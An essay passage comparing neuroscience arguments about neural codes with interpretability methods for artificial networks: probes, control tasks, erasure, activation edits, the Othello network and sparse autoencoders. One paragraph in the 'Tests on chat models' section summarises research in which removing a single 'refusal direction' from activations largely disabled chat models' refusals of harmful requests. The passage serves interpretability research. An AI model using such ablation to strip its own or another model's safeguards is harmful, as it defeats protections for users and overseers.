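In the best-known attack on neural codes, *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, Brette (2018) argued that neuroscientists attribute their own knowledge of an experiment to the brain. The journal published many commentaries on the paper, and he answered them in *Neural coding* (2019).

He begins with what a signal omits. Many mammals locate high-pitched sounds mainly by the difference in intensity between the two ears. Researchers found cells in the lateral superior olive, a brainstem area, whose firing rate rises or falls steadily with this difference, and said that the cells encode it. But the cells also respond to the sound's overall level, its mix of frequencies and its arrival times at the two ears. Suppose a cell fires 20 spikes both for a quiet sound that is 5 decibels stronger in one ear and for a loud sound that is 10 decibels stronger.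 An experimenter who plays only quiet sounds can translate 20 spikes into 5 decibels, but the rest of the brain can't unless it gets the overall level from somewhere else.

In *The brain uses all available information*, Brette concludes that a decoder of this kind uses both the spikes and the experimenter's knowledge of the protocol. He says that because the brain lacks that knowledge, such studies greatly overestimate the information available to it. He wants researchers to test decoders on very different sets of stimuli.

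One reply is that the brain has many cells. If a second cell responds to level but not to the difference between the ears, together they can distinguish 5 decibels from 10. The commentators Sidney Lehky and Anne Sereno proposed moving from single cells to populations, and from labels to the relations among population responses. Brette answered that a population's activity is no different in kind from one cell's, and that it is the observer who notices the relations. He is right that adding cells doesn't explain where a label comes from. But it reduces the ambiguity he began with, so his argument from ambiguity counts more against labels for single cells than against neural signals in general.

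In 2018, Tom Franken and colleagues found that earlier experimenters studying the sound cells had mistakenly recorded from local cells rather than the principal cells, which send signals to other areas and fire only briefly in response to sounds from one side. Brette blames the coding story for making the old picture so persuasive. The finding also supports asking where a signal goes before saying what it means, because other areas were not receiving the spikes the experimenters had decoded.

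A probe trained on a narrow set of pictures has the same weakness as the sound decoder, but the weakness is much easier to fix in a network, because a researcher can run any picture through it and record every activation. The later layers that read these activations also face fewer difficulties than Brette's argument assumes. In a language model, the activation for a word depends on the earlier text, and later layers also receive activations computed from that text. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so later layers don't receive input from a sensor whose properties drift.

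### Someone who already knows the correspondence

A code is useful only to someone who knows what its symbols stand for. Claude Shannon's theory of communication describes a sender and a receiver who have agreed on a code. Brette points out that an organism has access to only one end of the channel, so the theory fits an outside observer who can see both. In *What is computational neuroscience?*, he draws a similar contrast with instruments. The maker of a thermometer can mark where water freezes and boils, but an animal can't calibrate its senses against an external standard.

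Nizami goes further, arguing that the homunculus is really the laboratory. He claims that neurons have nothing that corresponds to the receiving half of Shannon's scheme, and that the laboratory staff fill that position because they know which stimuli they presented. He concludes that a figure for "information transmitted" shows, at best, how well the staff could use the recordings to tell the stimuli apart. His account of what such figures measure is hard to fault, though they can still set a limit on the animal's own performance.

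Among the commentators, Lee de-Wit and colleagues agreed that neuroscientists often study what an experimenter can decode, and said they should ask what the brain can decode. Brette rejected this too, because decoding a message means turning it back into its original form, and the brain doesn't turn its activity back into angles or decibels. A use theorist can drop the word "decode", because a reader only has to respond suitably and doesn't need to know the correspondence. Brette accepted something close to this. He said he didn't oppose representation, and suggested treating it as a process by which an animal anticipates the results of its actions. So he disagreed mainly with the decoding view, and only slightly with the view that use fixes meaning.

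A harder case comes from the psychologist C. R. Gallistel, who thinks that navigation requires stored quantities. To fly due east (90 degrees) when the sun is at 135 degrees, an animal must keep the sun 45 degrees to its right, and it must change that angle as the sun moves. Gallistel infers that the animal's brain subtracts one angle from another, and so must encode both. Brette replies that the evidence is all behavioral, so it shows that the animal flies as if it subtracted angles but leaves open what its brain does. This is a fair objection to the inference, but it doesn't show that Gallistel is wrong. If an experimenter could shift some internal state and the animal then changed course by the matching number of degrees, that would be evidence that its brain does subtract angles.

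Some artificial networks decode in Brette's literal sense. The first half of an autoencoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the second half rebuilds the picture from the list. Training adjusts both halves together until the rebuilt pictures resemble the originals, without anyone specifying what the numbers stand for. A matched sender and receiver can therefore develop without an interpreter. But the result is only another picture, so the autoencoder doesn't show how anything comes to recognize a fly in it.

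Max Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher, reject the vocabulary altogether in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). Developing Kenny's complaint, they argue that only whole animals see, decide or interpret, and that it makes no sense to say that a brain does or doesn't. They call the error the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They add that a "map" in the visual cortex isn't a map in the ordinary sense, since nobody follows conventions to draw or read it.

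Dennett replied that scientists knowingly attribute weakened versions of these abilities to parts of the brain, and that the test is whether this explains anything. Banning the words can't settle whether it does. Bennett and Hacker's criterion, taken from Ludwig Wittgenstein, is whether a thing behaves like a living human being. A layer of a network plainly doesn't, but a language model that holds a conversation does in some respects and not in others, so the criterion gives no clear answer for the model as a whole.

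### An office full of forms

Brette's remaining argument is about causes. He thinks that describing the brain in terms of codes treats it as a bureaucracy. One official looks at an image, fills in a form headed "orientation" and passes it on. Another reads the form, applies rules and fills in a different form. Reading the form doesn't change it, and it doesn't matter when it is read. In a brain, by contrast, cells affect one another continuously, a spike is over almost at once, and the animal's movements change what it senses next.

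Some commentators cited experiments in which electrically stimulating the auditory nerve makes people hear something, and stimulating the visual cortex biases what they see. Brette answered that this shows only that neural activity has effects, which he never denied. But in some experiments, stimulation also had the effect that scientists would predict from the label they had given the cells. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome stimulated cells in the motion area MT, and monkeys' judgments tended to shift toward the direction of motion that those cells preferred.

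His deeper worry is that interventions can mislead even when they work. In an office with twelve employees and ten parking spaces, early arrivals always find a space. A late arrival who starts coming early finds one too, so both observation and intervention suggest that arriving early solves the problem. But if everyone comes early, two people still have nowhere to park. Similarly, changing one activation in a network while the others stay fixed shows what that activation does in that setting, but a second unit may be able to take over its function. Researchers can at least change both at once, or thousands together, which is rarely possible in a brain.

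David Barack and Andrew Jaegle objected that a system full of loops can still be made up of simple one-way relations between pairs of parts. Brette replied with the example of three gears, each touching the other two. Any two would turn, but all three together are stuck, because neighboring gears must turn in opposite directions and three gears in a triangle can't all do so. Studying the gears in pairs wouldn't reveal this. The example shows that pairwise relations aren't enough for an explanation, but they can still be part of one, since the rule about neighboring gears is itself a pairwise relation and applying it around the triangle explains the jam.

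This argument barely applies to an ordinary image classifier. Each layer finishes its calculation before the next one starts, and reading an activation leaves it unchanged, so the classifier works like Brette's office. It also has one of the office's faults. Brette asks what the official in charge of orientation should write when the image contains no bar. Similarly, a typical classifier trained on ten kinds of object divides all its confidence among those ten, even when the picture shows something else.

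The argument is stronger for networks that act. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019), a commentary by Adam Santoro and colleagues, argues that coding is an insufficient guide to building a system that learns to pursue goals in a changing environment. Such a system's actions help determine its later inputs, so it has no fixed list of stimuli to encode. Santoro and colleagues add that the richest theoretical insights in AI had come from studying control, optimization and learning. Their claim is about how to build networks, and a network designed without considering codes may still contain activations that a label describes well. Engineers also routinely treat a network with loops as a chain by writing out each moment as a separate step, much as Barack and Jaegle suggested.

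### Internal models of movement

A recent critique extends the objection from codes to the models that the brain supposedly builds from them. According to a leading theory of movement, the brain keeps an internal model of the body. An inverse model computes the commands for a desired movement, and a forward model uses a copy of those commands to predict the sensory feedback. If the forward model predicts an elbow angle of 90 degrees and the senses indicate 84, the brain can use the 6-degree error to correct the movement and improve later predictions.

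Mangalam (2025), in *The illusion of internal models in biological movement*, rejects the whole theory of internal models. He first objects that an internal model needs a homunculus to interpret it, which begins a regress. He also argues that decades of research have failed to find such models in the brain, and that an internal model with enough adjustable parameters can fit any behavior. He says that defenders shift among three meanings of the term: a metaphor borrowed from engineering, a mechanism in particular brain areas, and a piece of mathematics. He proposes instead that movement emerges from the continuous interaction of nervous system, body and surroundings.

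The homunculus charge is the weakest of these, and Mangalam undermines it by accepting that internal models work well in engineered systems with explicitly programmed control loops, such as robotic arms. Nobody thinks a robotic arm contains an interpreter. It subtracts 84 from 90, and the difference changes the current to a motor. If the robot can use a prediction without a homunculus, a brain could too, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

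Mangalam's objection about flexible fitting is better, and it also applies to artificial networks. Suppose engineers train a network to move a robotic arm without programming a forward model into it. A researcher may find that a probe can read the arm's next position from the activations, and say that the network has learned to predict its own movements. By Mangalam's standard, that is a description fitted afterwards. To test it, the researcher could change the supposed prediction in the activations without changing the arm or its sensors. If the network then corrects for an error that never happened, by about the amount of the change, "prediction" is a good label for what that activation does, even though the researcher chose the word.

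## Does the system use what a decoder can find?

Editing the robotic arm's supposed prediction would show whether the network uses it, which a probe can't do. This matters more on the use view, because on that view a property is not part of the content if nothing downstream responds to it, even if a scientist can easily decode it. On the decoding view, a successful decoder has already found the content, whatever effects the signal has later.

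Experiments can't refute either view outright, because the disagreement is about what content is, but they can show how often it matters. If brains and networks used nearly everything a simple decoder finds, supporters of the two views would accept nearly the same labels. If much of it goes unused, decoding will regularly produce labels that a use theorist has to reject. The ideal-observer bound doesn't show how much is used, because it only limits how much a reader could get from a signal.

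### The decoder's dictum

Much of the evidence from people comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. A voxel is usually 2 or 3 millimeters across and contains a great many neurons. A researcher shows someone two kinds of picture, trains a linear decoder to distinguish them by the pattern of signals across voxels, and tests it on new scans.

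When a decoder can extract some information from a pattern of brain activity, researchers often take this as strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and say they think it is false. They find it stated or implied in studies and reviews from 2005 to 2014, some by the people who developed the method.

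Defenders of the dictum argue from biology that if the brain stores information in patterns across many cells, later cells must be able to read those patterns, and a linear decoder seems a fair stand-in for such a cell. They already distrust more powerful decoders, which could extract almost anything. Ritchie and colleagues answer that linear decoders are "informationally greedy" as well, because training leads them to exploit any difference between two sets of patterns, whether or not the brain uses it.

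Their main example is V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where physiologists know a good deal about what the cells do. Cells that prefer edges of the same orientation sit together in columns about 2 millimeters wide. A typical voxel is larger, so it mixes cells with different preferences and should give a decoder little information about orientation. Yet decoders can tell from V1 activity which way a set of stripes is tilted. Some researchers think each voxel happens to contain slightly more cells of one preference. Others suspect that decoders pick up a bias that runs across V1's whole map of the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the striped patch. V1 does represent orientation, so the decoder's label is right, but nobody knows whether the decoder relies on the same information the brain uses.

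Decoding accuracy can also be a misleading way to compare brain areas. In 2009, Seymour and colleagues decoded the direction of motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1 and 65 percent from the motion area MT, although single-cell recordings show that most cells in MT are selective for direction, compared with fewer than half in V1. A failure to decode information doesn't show that an area lacks it. Dubois and colleagues could not decode a face's identity from fMRI of certain face-selective areas in monkeys, although single cells in those areas carry strong information about it.

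These cases count most heavily against fMRI, because neurons don't use blood oxygen as a signal. A decoder of spikes, or a probe of a network's activations, works from signals that other parts of the system receive, but it can still find information that the system doesn't use. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of experiments that stimulate the visual cortex, gives an example from depth vision. If every dark dot in one eye's image matches a light dot in the other's, people see no coherent depth. Cells in the visual cortex still respond consistently to the offset between the images, so a scientist could decode an offset that doesn't produce the experience of depth.

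### Patterns that predict behavior

De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, ask whether the receiver of decoded information is the experimenter or the cortex. Behavior is evidence about what the cortex receives, because a person's answer depends on the information their own brain has used.

Williams, Dang and Kanwisher used this idea in 2007. They scanned people who were trying to tell shapes apart and compared correct trials with incorrect ones. In the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects, a decoder could identify the shape's category only on correct trials. Earlier visual areas also carried information about the category, but it was no clearer on correct trials than on incorrect ones. This suggests that people's answers depended on the lateral occipital pattern, but a lapse of attention could also explain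 the result if it blurred that pattern and separately caused the mistake.

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, made a more detailed prediction. A linear decoder gives each picture a score, and the sign of the score determines the category. Suppose a decoder for living things gives a picture of a dog a score of 3 and a picture of a starfish 0.5. If the brain draws a similar boundary between living and non-living things, people should be quicker to call the dog a living thing, because the evidence is less ambiguous.

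The experimenters scanned 15 people looking at 92 pictures and, in a second experiment, 15 people looking at 118. For each distinction, 50 other people sorted the same pictures online as fast as they could. The experimenters then trained a decoder on one small cluster of voxels after another across the brain. At each location, they tested whether the decoder could make the distinction and whether its scores predicted the reaction times.

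| Distinction | Voxels where the decoder worked | Voxels where its scores predicted reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, experiment 1 | 11,745 | 6,410 (animate pictures) |
| Animate or inanimate, experiment 2 | 8,824 | 2,015 (animate pictures) |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 (faces) |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 154 (pictures of other things) |

For animate pictures, the second count is 55 percent of the first in one experiment and 23 percent in the other. For inanimate pictures, the scores did not predict reaction times anywhere. The link with behavior was strongest in the higher visual areas. In parts of the frontal cortex, the decoder could tell animate from inanimate pictures, but its scores did not predict reaction times.

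The gap between the two columns doesn't measure how much information the brain ignores, because the people in the scanner were doing a different task and the brain may read some regions in a way that the scores don't capture. Grootswagers and colleagues also caution that a correlation with reaction time shows only that the information is in a suitable format. This might be because the region passes the information on, or because it shares a source with the region that matters.

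Ritchie and colleagues raise the same problem for behavior in general. Activity in V1 can predict whether someone will see a visual illusion, but they doubt that V1 represents anything so complex, because V1 might only influence the later areas that do. They propose testing whether the distances between patterns of activity fit a psychological model of how people judge similarity or make decisions. The reaction-time experiment is such a test. Its result is still a correlation, but it is better evidence than decoding accuracy alone, because there is no reason to expect a decoder that exploits a quirk of the scanner to predict which pictures people find hard.

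### Adding spikes to a monkey's brain

Salzman, Britten and Newsome's 1990 experiment directly tested whether a monkey's brain uses activity in MT to judge motion. The monkey watched a field of flickering dots, some of which moved together while the rest moved at random, and then looked toward one of two lights to report the direction. The experimenters placed an electrode in MT, where neighboring cells prefer the same direction, and made the coherent dots move either in that direction or in the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, they passed a weak current through the electrode while the dots were visible. If the brain uses those cells' spikes as evidence of motion in their preferred direction, the extra spikes evoked by the current should make the monkey report that direction more often.

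Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, report that electrical current significantly changed judgments of motion direction at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys. At 29 of the 30, it shifted the judgments toward the direction that the cells preferred. At one site, the current had the same effect as making another 7.7 percent of the dots move in that direction, and at another, it had the same effect as adding 20.1 percent.

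Several details make other explanations of the result less plausible. The monkeys earned a reward for reporting the dots' real direction, so they gained nothing by following the current. The lights' positions were not systematically related to the cells' preferred direction, so the current was probably not just triggering an eye movement. In one case, moving the electrode a quarter of a millimeter, to cells with the opposite preference, reversed the bias. Stimulating cells that respond to a different part of the visual field had little or no effect. In a later experiment by Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), monkeys answered whenever they were ready, and the current sped up decisions for the preferred direction and slowed decisions for the opposite one.

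Here the brain uses the cells for the same thing the decoder reads from them, but that isn't always the case, even in the same area. Many MT cells also respond to depth. Cicmil and Krug describe an experiment by Uka and DeAngelis in which stimulating these cells biased monkeys' judgments of large differences in depth but not of small ones, although some of the cells were sensitive enough to account for the fine judgments. In another experiment, by DeAngelis and Newsome, stimulating MT cells that preferred only a direction had a large effect on judgments of direction, while stimulating cells that preferred both a direction and a depth had little or no effect in two of three monkeys. A decoder could read the direction from either group. Published experiments in which stimulation has no effect are less common, so nobody knows how often this mismatch occurs.

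### Control tasks and erasure

Researchers who study networks ran into the same problem with probes. A probe can score well by learning the task itself, with little help from the structure of the activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in 2019, which they called a control task. Suppose a probe learns to read each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets an arbitrary label instead, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 12. Since those labels have no pattern, a probe can get them right only by memorizing which word has which label. They defined a probe's selectivity as

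selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

In their tests, a linear probe and a more flexible one both reached about 97 percent accuracy on real parts of speech. On the random labels, the linear probe reached about 71 percent and the flexible one about 93. The flexible probe's success is much weaker evidence about the activations, because it could have learned almost any labeling.

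High selectivity rules out one explanation of a probe's success, but it doesn't show that the network uses the property. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using training sets in which a property such as verb tense never varied. Tense could not help with the task, but probes could still read it from the networks' activations. Much of the information came from the word embeddings that the networks started with. In artificial tasks, probes could even detect properties that the researchers had added to the data as random noise.

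To find out whether a network uses a property, a researcher can erase it. Let a be an activation and w the weights of a linear probe. The researcher subtracts from a the part that lies along w:

a′ = a − ((w · a) / (w · w)) w

Suppose a is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives w · a = 4 and w · w = 2, so

a′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1)

The probe's weighted sum is now 1 − 1 = 0, as it will be for every input, so the probe can only guess. If a new probe finds the property along another direction, the researcher repeats the procedure until linear probes fail. If the network then does worse at its task, it was probably using something that the procedure removed.

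That "something" may be more than the property, because erasing hundreds of directions damages an activation whatever they represent. In a 2021 study of BERT, the language model from Harding's example, Yanai Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each erasure with the removal of the same number of random directions. BERT could normally identify about 94 percent of the words in a text from its last layer's activations. After the researchers erased information about parts of speech, it identified about 62 percent, compared with about 90 percent after the random removal. Erasing information about where phrases begin made no difference, although a probe had found it with 85 percent accuracy. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the property mattered to BERT's performance.

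### Tests on chat models

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues applied the same formula to 13 chat models with public weights, which developers had trained to refuse dangerous requests. They set w to the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Projecting w out of the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that several independent directions can each control refusal, so w is not the only one involved.

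Erasure tests whether a network needs some information. Replacing one value with another also tests Cao's requirement that the change in behavior fit the label. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They looked at features, which are directions in the activations that they treated as each representing one thing, and found some that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the replacement had only damaged the model, the answer would probably not have been California's capital.

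Such tests take more work than training a probe, and researchers don't always run them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still lists it as a problem for the field that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

### How an intervention can mislead

If an animal can no longer do something after a researcher silences part of its brain, that part did not necessarily do the job. Timothy Otchy and colleagues showed why in a 2015 study of zebra finches. Temporarily silencing a region called Nif badly disrupted the birds' songs, but after the researchers permanently destroyed Nif, the songs recovered on their own. Silencing Nif had disturbed HVC, a downstream region that controls song, and HVC returned to normal within about two days of the permanent damage. The song depended on HVC receiving roughly its usual level of input,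 but not on Nif's own contribution to the song.

Recovery after brain damage is also ambiguous evidence about whether an area was used. After Newsome and colleagues damaged a small part of MT in monkeys, the animals needed a motion signal several times stronger to judge its direction. With daily practice, they returned to normal within a week. Damage to the whole of MT on one side left a smaller but permanent deficit. Other pathways evidently took over some of MT's function, so the monkeys' recovery isn't evidence that MT had been unused.

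Artificial networks can compensate for a removed component immediately, without further training. This is partly because many language models rescale an activation to a standard length before computing the output. Suppose two components each contribute 3 toward the answer "Paris", and everything else contributes 8 in an unrelated direction. The length is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so the rescaled score for "Paris" is 6/10, or 0.6. If a researcher removes one component, the length falls to √(3² + 8²) ≈ 8.5, and the score is 3/8.5, or 0.35. Without the change in length, it would have been 0.3. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that this effect, together with later neurons that partly reverse the removal, makes components look less important than they are. The amount of repair varies from one input to the next.

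An intervention can also put a network into a state that it never enters by itself. Suppose one layer of an image classifier has two units, C and D. C is 1 for pictures with a fly and −1 for pictures without, but nothing downstream reads it. D is always 0, though the next layer would report a fly if D ever rose to 1. The network normally detects flies by some other route. Now a researcher studies the direction (1, 1), which combines the two units. A probe along it works perfectly, because C varies. The researcher takes a picture without a fly and changes its activation along that direction to match a picture with one:

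(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The network now reports a fly, because D is 1. The information is decodable and the edit has the predicted effect, yet the network never uses this direction to detect flies. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this illusion in 2023. Editing each unit separately avoids it. Changing C has no effect, and recordings show that D never changes in normal operation.

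Electrical stimulation of a brain carries a similar risk, since it makes neighboring cells fire in ways that no picture would. Cicmil and Krug describe monkeys that learned to detect a weak current in V1 and became worse at detecting faint things in the matching part of the visual field. Retraining them on the visual task reversed the effect, which suggests that the current and the pictures produced different patterns of activity. In MT, a current eight times the usual strength abolished the bias and made the monkeys' judgments worse overall. The usual current's effect is much harder to attribute to abnormal activity, because disruption alone would not favor one direction, let alone the one the cells prefer.

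### From causal relevance to causal role

Even a clean intervention may not show what a component does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call a component causally relevant if changing it changes the behavior. They distinguish this from its causal role, which is the operation it performs. Different accounts of that operation can predict the same change in behavior. They want researchers to state the operation they propose and work out its consequences, including which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

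Erasing the refusal direction, for example, stops a model from refusing. The direction might carry the model's assessment that a request is harmful, or only the decision to refuse. In 2025, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by also asking models whether a request was harmful. Pushing activations along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the models' answers about harm, while pushing them along a different direction led the models to treat harmless requests as harmful. Labeling the refusal direction "harmful" would therefore be wrong, even though intervening on it changes whether a model refuses.

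This step from relevance to role is one of five principles that Hu and colleagues draw from the history of neuroscience. Another is that information may be present without being used. They call such information "represented", a word that Ritchie and colleagues reserve for information with a function. Hu and colleagues also warn against assuming that whatever a method picks out, such as a single unit, is what carries out the computation. Studies they cite from 2018 and 2026 found that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much a task depends on it.

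Their other two principles concern how components fit together and what stays the same when the components change. For example, a mouse waiting to move has preparatory activity in both halves of its frontal motor cortex. When Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both, it did not return before the end of the wait. Each half could apparently restore the other. Such compensation misleads a researcher who tests one part at a time, but here it revealed how the parts were connected. Similarly, the parts of a language model that carry out a procedure may change during training while the procedure stays much the same, in which case a label for the procedure will stay accurate for longer than a label for any of the parts.

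All of these inferences also depend on researchers' methods. For example, the apparent effect of swapping activations between two inputs can vary with how researchers alter the input and score the output.

### What a successful intervention shows about content

An intervention that has the specific effect a label predicts shows that downstream parts respond to the signal as the label implies. When current passed through MT, the monkeys behaved as though more dots were moving in a particular direction, rather than just getting worse at the task. This rules out the possibility that the cells' motion signals mattered only to the experimenters, which a decoder alone could not do. On a use theory, it is good evidence that the cells' content has to do with motion.

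How precisely we can specify the content depends on the alternatives the experiment offered. When the monkeys had only two lights to choose from, "moving up" and "not moving down" predicted the same choice. Salzman and Newsome repeated the experiment in 1994 with eight possible directions, and the current still drew the monkeys toward the direction the cells preferred, which supports "moving up". Neither version shows whether the monkeys saw extra motion or only judged that it was there.

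In Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing the Texas features with California features shows that later layers used these features to choose a capital. The later layers would do the same whether the features stood for the state itself, the way people write about it, or a set of facts in which "Austin" goes with "Texas". Further edits could distinguish some of these possibilities. For example, if the same features also affect the model's answers about Texas's neighbors and climate, they do more than store a capital's name. But it is hard to think of an edit that would show whether the features stand for the state or for what people have written about it, because the model learned about Texas from text.

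## Do the labels express the network's categories or ours?

An edit can have exactly the effect a label predicts even though the label is wrong. A small network trained on the board game Othello is an example. Researchers knew the rules and could compute the true position after every move, but they still first described the network's activations in the wrong terms.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

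In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes color. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or D6, with no rules or description of the board. The network's top prediction for the next move was still illegal only 0.01 percent of the time.

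Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 percent of the time, not much better than probes of an untrained network. A more flexible, nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form. They also adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the other color, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

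*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda) describes a neuron that seemed to fire on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colors were reversed. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, which suggested a simpler description in which E2 held a disc of the player about to move and D1 held an opponent's disc. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty". These probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with about 75 percent for linear probes of color.

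Some arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. If black counts as 1 and white as −1, a disc's color is

c = m × t

| Turn | Disc belongs to | t | m | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black's | Player about to move | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| Black's | Opponent | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
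| White's | Player about to move | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| White's | Opponent | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

Suppose the activations contain m along some direction, and a linear probe has to predict c by multiplying m by a fixed weight. The weight with the smallest squared error is

average(m × c) / average(m²) = average(m × m × t) / 1 = average(t)

because m × m is always 1. With equal numbers of black and white turns, the average of t is 0, so the best the probe can do is ignore m. Giving it t as well doesn't help, because the color depends on the product of the two and a linear probe can only add them. If the researcher uses only black's turns, the average of t is 1 and the probe works. Nanda found that a color probe trained on one player's turns was nearly perfect, and that it worked reasonably well on the other player's turns with its output reversed.

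The 75 percent fits this explanation too. About 53 percent of squares are empty on average over a game. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the color of every disc would score 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 percent.

The original edits succeeded because turning a white disc black on black's turn is the same change as turning an opponent's disc into one's own. Researchers can tell the two labels apart only by comparing edits on black's turns with edits on white's. To turn a disc black, they have to push the activations toward "mine" on black's turns and toward "yours" on white's, but they can add the same direction on every turn to give a disc to the player about to move. When Nanda and colleagues added that direction, the network's predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without an edit.

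"Mine" is still a human label, and "belonging to whoever moves next" is more accurate because the network predicts moves for both sides and has no discs of its own. Even with the right label, the network's representation of the board doesn't always determine its prediction. Late in a game, the network often computed the full set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe could also read the board from a one-layer version of the network, but editing that representation did not affect the predicted next move.

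### Finding features and naming them

The Othello researchers knew the true board state and had only a few candidate labels. A general language model comes with no such list of candidates, and neurons are an awkward starting point because many seem to respond to unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that combines many neurons.

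A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It has a long list of them, called a dictionary, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries. One common version minimizes

|x − (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …)|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

Here x is the activation, each d is a direction of length 1, and each a is the nonnegative amount of that direction in the sum. The first term penalizes a poor match, the second penalizes large amounts, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The sum could be 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a total of 7, or 5 of the third alone. Both match the activation exactly, but using the third alone has a lower penalty because its total is smaller.

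A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers automate the labeling. They run the network on a large collection of text, pick out the passages where each feature is most active, and ask a language model what those passages have in common.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that naming a feature only by the inputs that activate it leaves out its effect on the network's output. In their example, a feature is most active in passages about competition in business and finance, but turning it up makes the network more likely to write about war. It seems to promote the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Naming a feature by its inputs alone fits the decoding view, that a signal's content lies in what causes it, while naming it by its outputs fits the use view,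 that content depends on what happens downstream.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues got names of the second kind by giving a language model the words that each feature promotes or suppresses. They compared the two kinds of name in two tests. In the input test, a language model used a name to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. In the output test, the researchers turned the feature up while the network generated text, and a judge tried to pick the resulting text out of three sets of text. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

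Names did better on the test that matched their source. For neurons in one Llama model, names based on inputs passed the input test 86 percent of the time, compared with 71 to 74 percent for names based on outputs. For features from a Gemma model, names based on inputs passed the output test 49 percent of the time, compared with 55 to 57 percent for names based on outputs. Names that combined both sources generally did best.

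The researchers also compared the input and output names of 100 features by hand, using only names that had passed both tests. The two names were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects of the feature and were more complete together. For another 23, the output name was a more general version of the input name. The other 13 pairs had no clear relation.

Names based on inputs also depend on which texts researchers use. Some features, called dead features, never activate on a standard collection of texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the words that such features promoted. These prompts activated 62 percent of the dead features they tried from one part of the Gemma model and 9 percent from another.

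### Good scores from random weights

A name can pass the input test even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of several language models with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model name the features. They scored each name by how well it helped a language model tell where the feature was active. In the larger models, names for features from random weights scored about as well as names for features from trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance only when they gave every word a new random input vector each time it appeared.

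This is probably because a random network still receives the same input vector every time a given word appears. A feature that responds to one word is easy to name, and random networks had many of these. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the standard score did not reflect this.

Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained networks. In their smaller models, trained weights did score higher than random ones. Earlier studies of a one-layer language model and of networks trained on chess had also found a clear advantage for trained weights. A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), kept the trained network but held parts of the autoencoder at random values. The features of this partly random autoencoder scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully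 trained one. A high score therefore shows that a name fits the texts that activate a feature, but it is weak evidence that the network learned the category.

### Many dictionaries for one network

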